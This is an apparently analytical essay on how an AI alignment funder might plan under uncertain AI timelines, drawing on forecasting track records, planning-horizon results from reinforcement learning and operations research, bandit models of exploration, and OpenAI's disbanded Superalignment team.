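These people expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all subjects, the typical individual did no better than either assuming no change or simply extrapolating the trend. Taking the median of people's forecasts helped a lot, but even the median did not beat the trend. So by the strict definition, three-year forecasts added little to simple extrapolation. However, that comparison mixes AI with bioweapons,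 energy and nuclear weapons, and many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which simple rules predict well.

The forecasting website Metaculus has an older set of forecasts from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The questions looked from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 of 111 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in the pooled forecasts, but they only narrowly beat chance, meaning a forecast that treated every value in the possible range as equally likely. Their average score was 0.70, where chance scores zero and the average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. The forecasts were therefore calibrated but carried little information. Metaculus reports better results on a larger set of 152 AI questions, where its forecasts clearly beat naive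 rules.

Prieto also found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, which doesn't fit a simple picture of accuracy falling steadily each year. Over these periods, accuracy depended more on the subject of the forecast than on how far ahead it was made.

The longest record of AI forecasts covers about six and a half years. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked experts when AI would reach various narrow milestones. Levermore (2023), writing for Rethink Priorities, judged that the median forecasts implied AI would reach nine milestones by early 2023, and that it had reached ten. The experts predicted the overall pace very well but were much less accurate about which milestones would come first (the Brier score was 0.21). Levermore warned that some of the judgements were subjective and that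 accuracy on these questions may not carry over to later ones.

Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026, published in August 2021, is the best-known test of a forecast that describes how AI might look rather than listing dates. Collier (2026) reviews it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of agents that check each other's work, all at roughly the right times. He also expected a fight between the US and China over chips, but two years later than it happened. However, he thought agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, whereas companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to split Americans into separate political internets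 by 2026.

Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky with the exact years. People are also more likely to revisit a scenario that came true than one that didn't, so a funder can learn from his success that a useful five-year forecast is possible, but can learn little about how often people make one.

### Whether the errors can be corrected

A forecast with a consistent error is still informative to someone who knows the error and can adjust for it. Many recent AI forecasts erred in the same direction, so a funder might hope to correct them.

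Todd forecast AI progress with some success. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread benchmark scores. Scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so people who expect them to rise in equal steps will be surprised. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says later forecasts were more accurate. But a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

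Correcting forecasts for a past bias works only if the bias is stable. Levermore found that the 2016 experts would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or sooner by the same factor (0.29). Prieto cites a 2021 analysis that found weak signs that forecasters overestimated the speed of AI progress. In Prieto's own data, people underestimated performance on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so adjusting every forecast towards faster progress would have made some of them worse. A funder who had studied these records in 2023 would have had no reason to make the correction that was needed in 2025.

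A correction for benchmark forecasts may not apply to arrival dates either. FrontierMath scores came close to Todd's 2030 forecast in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. If a funder shortened the wait for transformative AI in the same proportion, Ord's median of 2038 would move to late 2029. That would be a very large change to base on one mathematics test. Ord's markers for transformative AI include mass unemployment and faster technological progress worldwide. These are closer to the effects on GDP and jobs, which forecasters didn't underestimate, than to benchmark scores. But AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, and companies pay only for AI that they find useful. Some movement towards earlier dates seems justified, but these records don't show how much.

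Mathematics gives the clearest warning against relying on distant predicted dates. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026, less than two years after the researchers' forecast, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which its AI agents had found. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most people, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Planners therefore can't rely on a predicted date to tell whether an event is near or distant.

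### Why informed people still disagree

So far, scoring forecasts has not shown whose timelines to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the scored questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

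Epoch AI explains why the records might not settle the argument. Someone can expect AI to arrive late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores will mean less than they seem to. Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about what high scores will mean, so a year in which every benchmark rose as predicted would not show which of them was right. When Lifland's median for AGI was about 2031, Erdil argued that it was several decades away. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, which is still a decade or more later than some equally well-informed people expect.

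A funder shouldn't rely on a single expert's stated uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty made up only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and disagreement between experts made up the other half. Averaging several forecasts helps, and in Tetlock's data it helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, which supports Ord's approach. But averaging can't remove an error that all the experts share, as the mathematics forecasts showed.

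Distance in years may also be the wrong measure of how hard a forecast is. Kokotajlo points out that *AI 2027* covered fewer years than his 2021 scenario but more changes in technology, including AI systems that speed up their own improvement. If AI research now moves twice as fast, a forecast three years ahead may be as hard as one six years ahead used to be. Existing forecasting records would then overstate how well people can predict the next few years.

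In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, though nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to other kinds. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters. Our funder could therefore get good short-range forecasts cheaply. Conditional forecasts would help it most, such as how much more likely companies would be to adopt a monitor if the engineers built it, but Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that still need testing. Nobody can score an AI's seven-year forecasts until seven years have passed.

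### What an alignment planner needs to forecast

Choosing between the two projects requires at least four kinds of forecast, and the evidence covers them very unevenly.

| What the planner needs to know | Most relevant scored forecasts | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| When transformative AI arrives | Dates for narrower milestones, about six years ahead | Good on the overall pace, weak on which came first |
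| What type of system it is | Kokotajlo's scenario, five years ahead | Right about chatbots, reasoning and agents, wrong about how companies would train agents |
| Which developers lead | Combined revenue of leading companies, one to two years ahead | Too low, and no test of who would be ahead |
| What governments and the public do | Public concern one year ahead, propaganda five years ahead | Far too high in both cases |

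Nobody can score forecasts of transformative AI itself until it arrives or the predicted dates pass. The next questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. The result would be a useful test, but too late to help with a grant in December 2026.

Each project depends on different rows of the table. The engineers need to know what kind of model companies will be using in 2028 and whether those companies will agree to install a monitor. Kokotajlo's scenario gives some hope of predicting the kind of model, especially if the engineers can design a monitor that doesn't depend on exactly how companies train it. Whether companies will agree is closer to a political question, and political forecasts have a poor record even a year ahead. The mathematicians'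 theory is supposed to depend less on the design of the system, so they mainly need to know whether they have until 2033. Informed people still disagree about that, and we can't tell from their past scores whom to believe.

No study has measured how forecast accuracy affects the choice of alignment projects. These records show whether people predicted events, but not what happened to the projects researchers chose because of those predictions. A benchmark forecast could miss by 20 points without changing which project was best, while a small error in predicting what companies would agree to install could make two years of engineering useless.

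A funder could start collecting the missing evidence from its own grants. Open Philanthropy records numerical long-range forecasts about its own work, partly to find out whether it can make them well. Before paying the engineers, our funder could record the chance that the leading models will still reason in readable text in December 2028 and the chance that at least one large AI company will be using the monitor by then, along with what each outcome would imply for the grant. It could do the same for the mathematicians at each review. After ten or twenty grants, it would have some idea which forecasts had been informative and which had mattered.

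## Whether weak long-range forecasts justify short-range plans

A funder who can't tell what AI will be like in 2033 may decide to plan only as far as 2029. A machine learning result appears to support this. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that someone with a poor model of the world can get better long-run results by planning as if the long run mattered less.

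The result depends on the difference between the planning horizon and the evaluation horizon. A funder that cares how things stand in 2046 but chooses its grants only by their effects up to 2029 has a long evaluation horizon and a short planning horizon.

Jiang and colleagues measure both horizons with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The usual measure of the horizon's length is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100 steps if γ is 0.99 and two steps if γ is 0.5. If each step is a year, a three-year horizon means a γ of two-thirds. Results then keep 44% of their value after two years and 6% after seven, so the theory's expected benefit would have to be about 7.6 times the monitoring project's for the two to rank equally.

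Discounting by a factor of γ per step has the same effect as assuming a 1 − γ chance at each step that everything ends. By looking only three years ahead, our funder would therefore be planning as if there were a 33% chance each year that everything ends. If it believes the chance is 10%, it needs another reason for such a short horizon. The inaccuracy of its forecasting model might be a good enough reason.

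### Ignoring the future or trusting a bad model

The planner in the 2015 paper faces a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving to each state after an action. The planner knows the rewards but estimates the probabilities from n observations of each action in each state. It then adopts the plan that would be best if those estimates were exactly right. The loss is how much worse this plan does in the real world, over the full evaluation horizon, than the best possible plan.

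Let H be the planning horizon, Hₑ the evaluation horizon and R the largest reward available in one step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

R × (Hₑ − H) + 2R × H² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n).

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state, and N is the number of plans that are best at that horizon under at least one set of probabilities.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which disappears if the planner uses the full horizon. The second is the loss from trusting the estimates. It grows with the square of the horizon, and N, the number of candidate plans, grows too. At a horizon of one step, there is normally only one candidate, the plan that always takes the largest immediate reward. At long horizons, a problem with ten states and two actions has at least 256. More candidates make it more likely that one looks best only because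 of an error in the data, which statisticians call overfitting.

One term shrinks as the horizon gets longer and the other grows, so the bound is usually smallest at an intermediate horizon. If N stays fixed and E is the square root, the best horizon is 1/(4E). Four times as much data halves E, which doubles the best horizon.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With ten states, two actions, an evaluation horizon of 100 steps, 95% confidence and the largest possible N, the best horizon is only about ten steps even after 10,000 observations of every action in every state. At that horizon, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 95R, when the worst conceivable loss is 100R. The formula shows which way the best horizon moves as data accumulate, but experiments are needed to show whether the effect matters.

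### A thousand random problems

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and judged every plan at a discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they simulated datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs, then planned with eleven different discount factors.

Loss was high when planning considered only the next reward, lower when it looked a little further ahead, and higher again when it used the full horizon. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed at about 0.65 or lower, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly three steps instead of 100. Even with 50 runs, or about 25 observations of each action in each state, planning over the full horizon gave worse results than planning over a shorter one.

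More recent work on simulated machines found a similar pattern. In *Certified World Models* (2026), a program used a learned model to swing a jointed arm upright. The model's predictions were useful for about 82 steps, but the best plans looked only 41 steps ahead, and plans of 164 steps or more never succeeded. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner that checked the real situation at every step did best when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. Extending its horizon from the usual 6 steps to 20 reduced its score on three of the four tasks, by 9% to 86%.

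However, the random problems in the 2015 experiment are not much like a seven-year research programme. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so its effects probably faded within a few steps and a planner lost little by looking no further. A short horizon can be disastrous when the reward comes only at the end. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, where a planner that discounts the future may never walk to a goal it could easily reach.

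Suppose the theory programme costs 1 a year for seven years and yields 20 at the end, a net gain of 13. With a three-year planning horizon, the funder counts costs of 2.8 and a benefit of 1.2, so it never starts the programme. It would make the same mistake even if its forecasts were perfect.

### Doubting distant claims one at a time

Overfitting is still a danger for funders. Suppose twenty teams propose seven-year programmes, each truly worth 10, and the funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 19. A funder who believed it would choose that programme over a near-term project reliably worth 12.

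The funder could avoid this mistake by ignoring everything after 2029, or by expecting the best-looking programme to be worse than it looks. Suppose the programmes' real values also vary, with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking one will appear to be worth about 23 but really be worth about 17 on average, because half of its apparent lead is error. The funder should still choose it over the project worth 12, but a three-year plan would exclude it.

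Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, found a related fault in shorter horizons. They proved that lowering the discount factor gives the same plan as keeping the full horizon but assuming that, with some probability, the next state doesn't depend on what the planner does. If the discount factor is 0.99 for evaluating plans but 0.5 for making them, that probability is about one half at every step. It is the same whether the planner has observed an action twice or a hundred times, although a planner should trust well-tested estimates more. In their experiments, a correction that weakened as observations accumulated did better than a shorter horizon.

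The difference matters most when a planner knows much more about some things than others. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that lowering the discount factor helped most when data were scarce and evenly spread. Our funder's evidence about 2033 is scarce but very uneven. It has little idea which company will lead by then, but it knows fairly well how long a doctorate takes, and it can be sure that a correct proof will still be correct. If it discounts everything by date, it treats these as equally doubtful. It would do better to distrust a detailed story about how one company will adopt the theory, while still relying on what it knows about how long researchers take to train.

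*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly suggests allowing more elaborate plans where the model is more accurate. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) showed that planners could usefully look further ahead after learning from similar tasks. A funder might therefore study how long other theoretical fields took to affect engineering, though alignment may be different.

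### When more information changes nothing

Operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should run things, includes work on how far ahead planners must look before information about later periods stops affecting what they should do today.

Firms often use a rolling horizon. A factory, for example, plans production for the next several months, carries out the first month's plan, then makes a new plan with the latest information. The planning period is a forecast horizon if the best decision for the first month stays the best whatever happens after the period ends. A factory that can find a forecast horizon every month does as well as one that plans for all future months.

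In *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure*, Federgruen and Tzur found that the forecast horizon for firms deciding how much stock to order usually covered only a few orders. But Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) showed in *How long is long enough?* that energy storage may have no forecast horizon at all.

They also found a simple test in which a battery's operator plans twice, first requiring the battery to finish as empty as possible and then as full as possible. If both plans leave the same charge at the end of the first day, no later change in prices can alter what the operator should do that day. A funder could similarly plan twice, first assuming that whatever its grants leave behind in December 2029 is worthless, and then that it is worth as much as anyone could reasonably claim. A simple six-month monitor might be a good choice under both assumptions. The theory programme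 would look useless under the first and possibly excellent under the second, so the funder can't decide whether to fund it by planning only to 2029. The proof relies on special features of energy storage, so for grants this is only a rough check.

De-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, note that a battery that charges and empties quickly hardly needs distant price forecasts. Slower storage, such as hydrogen, needs them more, and its performance drops more when they are wrong. For every type of battery they studied, the best planning horizon became shorter as forecasts became less certain. The mathematicians resemble the slow storage because their work depends more on distant conditions, which nobody can forecast well.

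### Paying for forecasts

Sethi and Sorger add a price for forecasts in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*. In their example, a factory can buy exact forecasts of demand, paying 0.01 for the current period, 0.02 for the next, and so on. At the start, it buys forecasts for one, two or three periods, depending on what each one reveals. Two periods later, it buys none, because demand has just been at its highest level and will probably stay high, so the factory should produce as much as it can whatever the forecast.

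They also prove that if distant forecasts are expensive enough, there is a fixed limit to how far ahead anyone should buy them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit comes where each further period's forecast costs more than 19 times the most the factory could lose in one period. Few forecasts cost that much, but a funder could easily spend more on predicting 2033 than the forecast is worth.

In *Rolling Planning Horizons*, Lee and Denardo (1986) proved that, in a standard model of stock orders, ending a plan at time T costs at most the value of perfect information about what comes after T. If that value is small, the plan is long enough, but if it is large, better forecasts may be worth getting.

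Suppose the monitoring project is worth 5, all of it by 2029, and the theory will turn out to be worth either 12 or nothing some years later. A funder who ignores those later years chooses the monitor. If the theory has a 25% chance of success, a funder who could learn the outcome in advance would get 6.75 on average, so ignoring the later years loses at most 1.75 in expected value. The actual loss is zero, because the theory's expected value is only 3. If the chance is 60%, the limit rises to 4.2 and the actual loss is 2.2, because the theory's expected value is 7.2.

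### What is left when the plan ends

In the last period of Sethi and Sorger's example, the factory owes its customers 1.5 units and produces nothing. The model assigns no value to stock and no cost to unfilled orders after that period, although real customers would still be waiting for their units.

A funder makes a mistake if it ignores returns that come after its plan ends. Suppose training a researcher costs 1 unit and returns 0.2 units a year from the second year. Over a three-year plan, the funder would count returns of 0.4 and reject the training. But if the researcher can be expected to do four more years of useful work after the plan ends, that adds 0.8. The total return is then 1.2, so the training is worth paying for.

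Making a new plan every year wouldn't correct the error. In 2027 the funder would again plan only three years ahead and reject the training, and it would do the same in 2028. If the deadline turns out to be 2046, the funder will have gone twenty years without training anybody.

The credit for later years must still allow for the deadline. If the hazard rate is a constant h and the researcher would keep working until the deadline, the expected return is

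0.2 × (1 − h)² / h.

This is 1.62 at a hazard rate of 10%, 0.96 at 15% and 0.64 at 20%, so the training is worthwhile only if the rate is below about 15%. A funder that expects a very early deadline is right to reject the training, but it should base that decision on its estimate of the deadline, not on how many years its plan covers.

Unfinished research also deserves credit, though less than finished research. The theory programme costs 1 a year and yields 20 if it is completed. If the deadline hasn't arrived by December 2029, the mathematicians will have four years of work left and, at a hazard rate of 10% a year, a 66% chance of finishing. After subtracting the expected cost of those four years, their unfinished theory is worth about 9.7 to the funder. A funder who gives it no value in a three-year plan would count only the cost of three years of salaries.

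Baker and Peterson, in *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules*, found that sensible assumptions about the end of a plan can dramatically improve the results. Sethi and Sorger also cite simulations by McClain and Thomas, who concluded that such assumptions might be more useful than forecasts for additional periods. This is encouraging for a funder that can't describe 2033, because it can instead estimate what trained people, savings and partial results would be worth to it in 2029. These estimates are also forecasts, and applicants have a motive to exaggerate them, but they require much less detail than a plan for each later year.

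### Decisions that come round only once

Most of this theory comes from decisions that people make repeatedly. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* classifies more than 200 papers, most of them about inventory, production, capacity, machine replacement and warehousing. A shop that orders too little stock this week can order more next week.

The economists Millner and Heyen (2020), in *Prediction*, argue that people often mistake great uncertainty about the long run for a need to predict it. If a planner can adjust easily, accurate short-range forecasts are much more valuable than long-range ones. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), which summarises their work, contrasts such a planner with a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather is bad.

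If companies start using a different kind of model in 2027, the engineers can redesign their monitor, perhaps after losing a few months. Deciding when to start a seven-year theory is more like the farmer's decision, because nobody can go back in 2031 and start it in 2026. A company choosing how to train a transformative system may also get only one attempt, because it can't replan if the method fails and people lose control.

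Long-range information is more valuable when a decision can't be corrected later, but it is no easier to get. If the funder can't find out what 2033 will be like, it might prefer work that would be useful in many possible futures, or a small first grant that keeps the programme on schedule.

The machine-learning results also depend on the planner having relevant data. In the random problems, errors came from having too few observations of a process that never changed, and more observations would have reduced them. Nobody has observed a transition to transformative AI, and the process may change before it happens. If n, the number of observations, is zero, the bound doesn't give a best horizon.

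To choose a planning horizon, Jiang and colleagues divided their data into three parts, planned with two and checked the plan against the third. This method did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. A funder with records of many two-year grants could eventually do something similar for its next two-year grant. But it couldn't use those records to decide whether to fund a seven-year theory project, because none of the grants ran long enough.

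Short-range planning is therefore much easier to justify for the details of a project than for the choice of what to fund. The engineers should probably plan their monitor's features six months at a time. The mathematicians can also leave most of their later steps open, but the funder has to decide now whether to start their programme, and a plan that ends in 2029 would leave out nearly all of the theory's intended uses.

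## How much to explore when time may run out

Testing an uncertain approach, such as the mathematicians', takes time and money that could go to something more dependable. Exploitation means pursuing the best line of work known so far, while exploration means trying uncertain lines to learn how useful they are. Exploration usually takes time and money at first and brings benefits later, so a deadline can arrive before the benefits do.

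The standard model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each play brings in some money and some information about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record may never find a better one, but continuing to test them all wastes many plays on bad machines.

Suppose the engineers have a way of improving monitors that yields 1 unit of good a year. A new approach has a 20% chance of yielding 3 a year and otherwise yields nothing, and a year's trial would reveal which. If T years remain, the known approach yields T. The new one yields 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average in its first year. After that, the engineers keep it if it works and go back to the old one if it doesn't, so they average 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 a year. The total is

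0.6 + 1.4 × (T − 1) = 1.4T − 0.8,

which is more than T if T is more than 2.

| Years left | Total from the known approach | Average total from trying the new one | Yearly yield at which a known approach would match the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.2 | 2.1 |

With one year left, the engineers would have no later year to use what they learned. If the trial took k years instead of one, it would be worthwhile only with more than 2k years left, so a quick test can be worthwhile even close to a deadline. If the chance of success were 5% instead of 20%, a one-year trial would be worthwhile only with more than 9.5 years left, instead of more than two.

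*The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on such problems, recommends comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one, as the last column does. This comparison gives each option a score, called its Gittins index, and the planner works on the option with the highest score. If more than a year remains, the new approach scores above its average yield of 0.6 because the score includes the value of learning and then switching.

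The index rule is exactly right only under certain conditions, such as a constant discount rate or, equivalently, a constant hazard rate. At a hazard rate of h, the new approach's index is 3/(1 + 4h), which is 2.1 when h is 10%, 1.4 at 30% and 1.0 at 50%.

The best policy can therefore differ between a known end date and a constant hazard rate. If the engineers knew that everything would end in exactly ten years, the score would start at 2.1 and fall every year, and they should stop trying such approaches once two years remained. With a 10% hazard rate, the score would stay at 2.1 until the deadline arrived, so they would never have a reason to stop.

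### The mean number of years left

Nobody knows T, but the funder in this example needs only its mean, because both totals rise in a straight line with T. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one year is left and a 40% chance that ten are. The mean is then 4.6 years, so the trial gains 0.4 × 4.6 − 0.8, or about 1.0, on average. It loses 0.4 if one year is left and gains 3.2 if ten are, so a funder that planned for the median of one year would not pay for it.

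Timelines are usually skewed in this direction because transformative AI can't arrive before today but could be many decades away. In autumn 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation, asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI. Their median was 9 years and their mean 14.6, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. A five-year trial with the same odds as the engineers' would need more than ten years to be worth running, so it would be worthwhile if judged by the mean but not by the median.

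However, one MIRI researcher expected AGI to take 52 years, which raised the mean. A mean can depend heavily on the most distant dates, which people know least about. The calculation also assumes that a year of work does the same good whenever the deadline comes. If neglect made each year of work more than about five times as valuable with a one-year deadline as with a ten-year one, the trial would no longer be worthwhile.

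A funder needs to know more than the mean time left to judge the mathematicians' programme, because their theory may yield nothing until they finish it. A funder certain that it had exactly six years would never start a seven-year programme. One that saw an even chance of having one year or eleven, which also has a mean of six, might reasonably pay for it.

### Approaches that stop working

In the standard bandit model, a good machine stays good, so a gambler who has almost certainly found the best one can stop exploring. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) studies options that expire, as online advertisements do, so the gambler has to keep trying new ones indefinitely. In tests that included payoffs based on a real advertising system, methods designed for expiring options did significantly better than the standard ones.

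Alignment methods can also become obsolete, as may happen to monitors that depend on readable reasoning. Suppose the engineers' new approach, if it works, has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete each year after the trial. A success would then add 2 units a year for only one more year on average. With a 20% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.4 units, the same amount the engineers give up to run the trial, so they would only break even, even if the deadline never came. If the yearly chance of obsolescence were 25%, the trial would have an expected net gain of 0.8 units.

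When methods become obsolete quickly, each discovery is less valuable, but people also need to replace the methods they already use. A near deadline makes discoveries less valuable without creating that need for replacements. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* adds that a planner who knows roughly when an option will disappear should stop exploring it before then. If the engineers expect readable reasoning to disappear within a year, they should put very little effort into finding out whether a better monitor could read it.

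### Which project to examine first

A funder often has to pay for a pilot study before it knows what a project is worth. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order in which to inspect such options when the searcher will finally choose one. Leaving aside the time that inspections take, each option has a reservation price z, which satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

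where c is the cost of inspection and X is what the option turns out to be worth. A searcher who already had something worth z would gain nothing on average by inspecting the option. The rule is to inspect the option with the highest reservation price first, and to stop once the best one found so far is worth more than every remaining reservation price.

For example, suppose a pilot for project A costs 1 and will show whether the project is worth 10 or 6, which are equally likely. A pilot for project B costs 2, and B has a 20% chance of being worth 25 and is otherwise worth nothing. A has the higher average value and the cheaper pilot, but its reservation price is 8 and B's is 15, so the funder should start with B.

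This order yields 8.6 on average, compared with 8.4 for starting with A. The 2023 survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* describes a similar example from Weitzman's paper. A searcher who starts with the safer option will always inspect the riskier one too, but one who starts with the riskier option may be able to stop there.

Lack of time can reverse the order. If the funder can run only one pilot and won't back a project without one, A is better, because it yields 7 on average after the cost of the pilot and B yields 3. But the funder may not need to test everything it backs. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the best order and stopping point can both change if the searcher may choose an option without inspecting it. Here, the funder could test B and back A untested if B failed, which averages 9.4 with only one pilot. A's pilot wasn't worth paying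 for, because even the worse result would not have made the funder reject A. A funder short of time should therefore use its pilots on long shots, provided it is right about which projects are dependable.

### Exploring for a whole field

A field can test several ideas at once. If five groups each spend a year on a different approach, and each approach independently has a 20% chance of working, there is a 67% chance that at least one does. A single group testing one approach a year would need five years to reach the same chance, which may be more time than it has. The advantage is smaller if the approaches share a weakness. AI agents that can run trials cheaply may increase it.

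Sharing results also makes exploration worthwhile closer to a deadline. Suppose ten groups use the engineers' known approach. If one of them tries the new approach and publishes the result, all ten can use it from the second year. The group running the trial still loses 0.4 in the first year, but every group gains an average of 0.4 in each later year. For the whole field, the trial is worthwhile if more than 1.1 years remain, instead of two.

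But each group would rather have another group run the trial. With a year and a half left, the group that runs it can expect to lose 0.2 while the other nine each gain 0.2, so no group has a reason to volunteer, although the field as a whole would gain 1.6. With five years left, a group gains 1.2 if it runs the trial and 1.6 if another group does, so they may all wait. A funder that cares about the whole field can solve this by paying one group to run the trial.

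The benefit depends on groups publishing what they learn. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought it very good that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches to interpretability research, as long as both kept publishing their advances, but the companies may have commercial reasons not to.

Organisations can also drop exploration that would benefit them. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March argued that refining existing methods brings quicker and more certain returns than looking for new ones. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore tend to do more of what already works, which can be effective in the short run and ruinous in the long run. March also simulated an organisation whose members learned its shared beliefs while the organisation revised those beliefs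 to reflect the views of its best-informed members. The shared beliefs ended up more accurate if members adopted them slowly, because unusual opinions survived long enough for others to learn from them. A field in which everybody quickly adopts the same view of what is urgent may lose that benefit.

### Evidence on how people explore

In laboratory games, people explore more when they have longer to use what they learn. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, had participants choose between two simulated slot machines. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, the machines had different average payouts, and individual payouts varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 8 points. The researchers dictated the first four plays, split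 either two and two or three and one between the machines. Participants then had either one free choice or six.

When participants had six choices to make, they were more likely to seek information, for example by playing the machine they had seen less often. Wilson and colleagues call this directed exploration. Participants also chose less consistently, which led them to explore by chance. Random choices may do little harm in a game with many plays, but picking a seven-year research programme at random could waste years of work.

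The experiment shows that people adjust in the right direction, but not that they explore the right amount. Participants also knew exactly how many choices they had left, which no alignment funder does. A later study, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, measured exploration across several games of this kind but found no link between it and personality or psychiatric assessments. The games may therefore reveal little about how someone would manage a research budget.

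Evidence from real grants is more relevant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, working paper 2009, journal version 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its scientists change direction. National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal. Azoulay and colleagues compared the change in HHMI scientists' output after their appointment with the change for similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group.

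They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also moved into new lines of research. They had more failures, as one would expect if they were taking more risks, and published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work.

HHMI chose its scientists carefully and may have spotted promise that the researchers couldn't measure, so the funding terms may not explain the whole difference. Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether research was useful. Still, the study is a reason not to stop a programme too readily. If the mathematicians' first definition fails after eight months, the funder should ask whether the whole approach has failed or only that attempt. But tolerating early failure helps only if there are later years in which to succeed, and HHMI's scientists had no reason to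 expect a deadline.

### Three groups that changed course

Since 2023, OpenAI, MIRI and Google DeepMind have all ended or reduced ambitious alignment research. Statements from the time show what persuaded people, but the three cases don't show whether the change was right, because a group that drops a line of research gets no more results from it.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. A new team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

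The company disbanded the team after ten months. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also said the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more. One person said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

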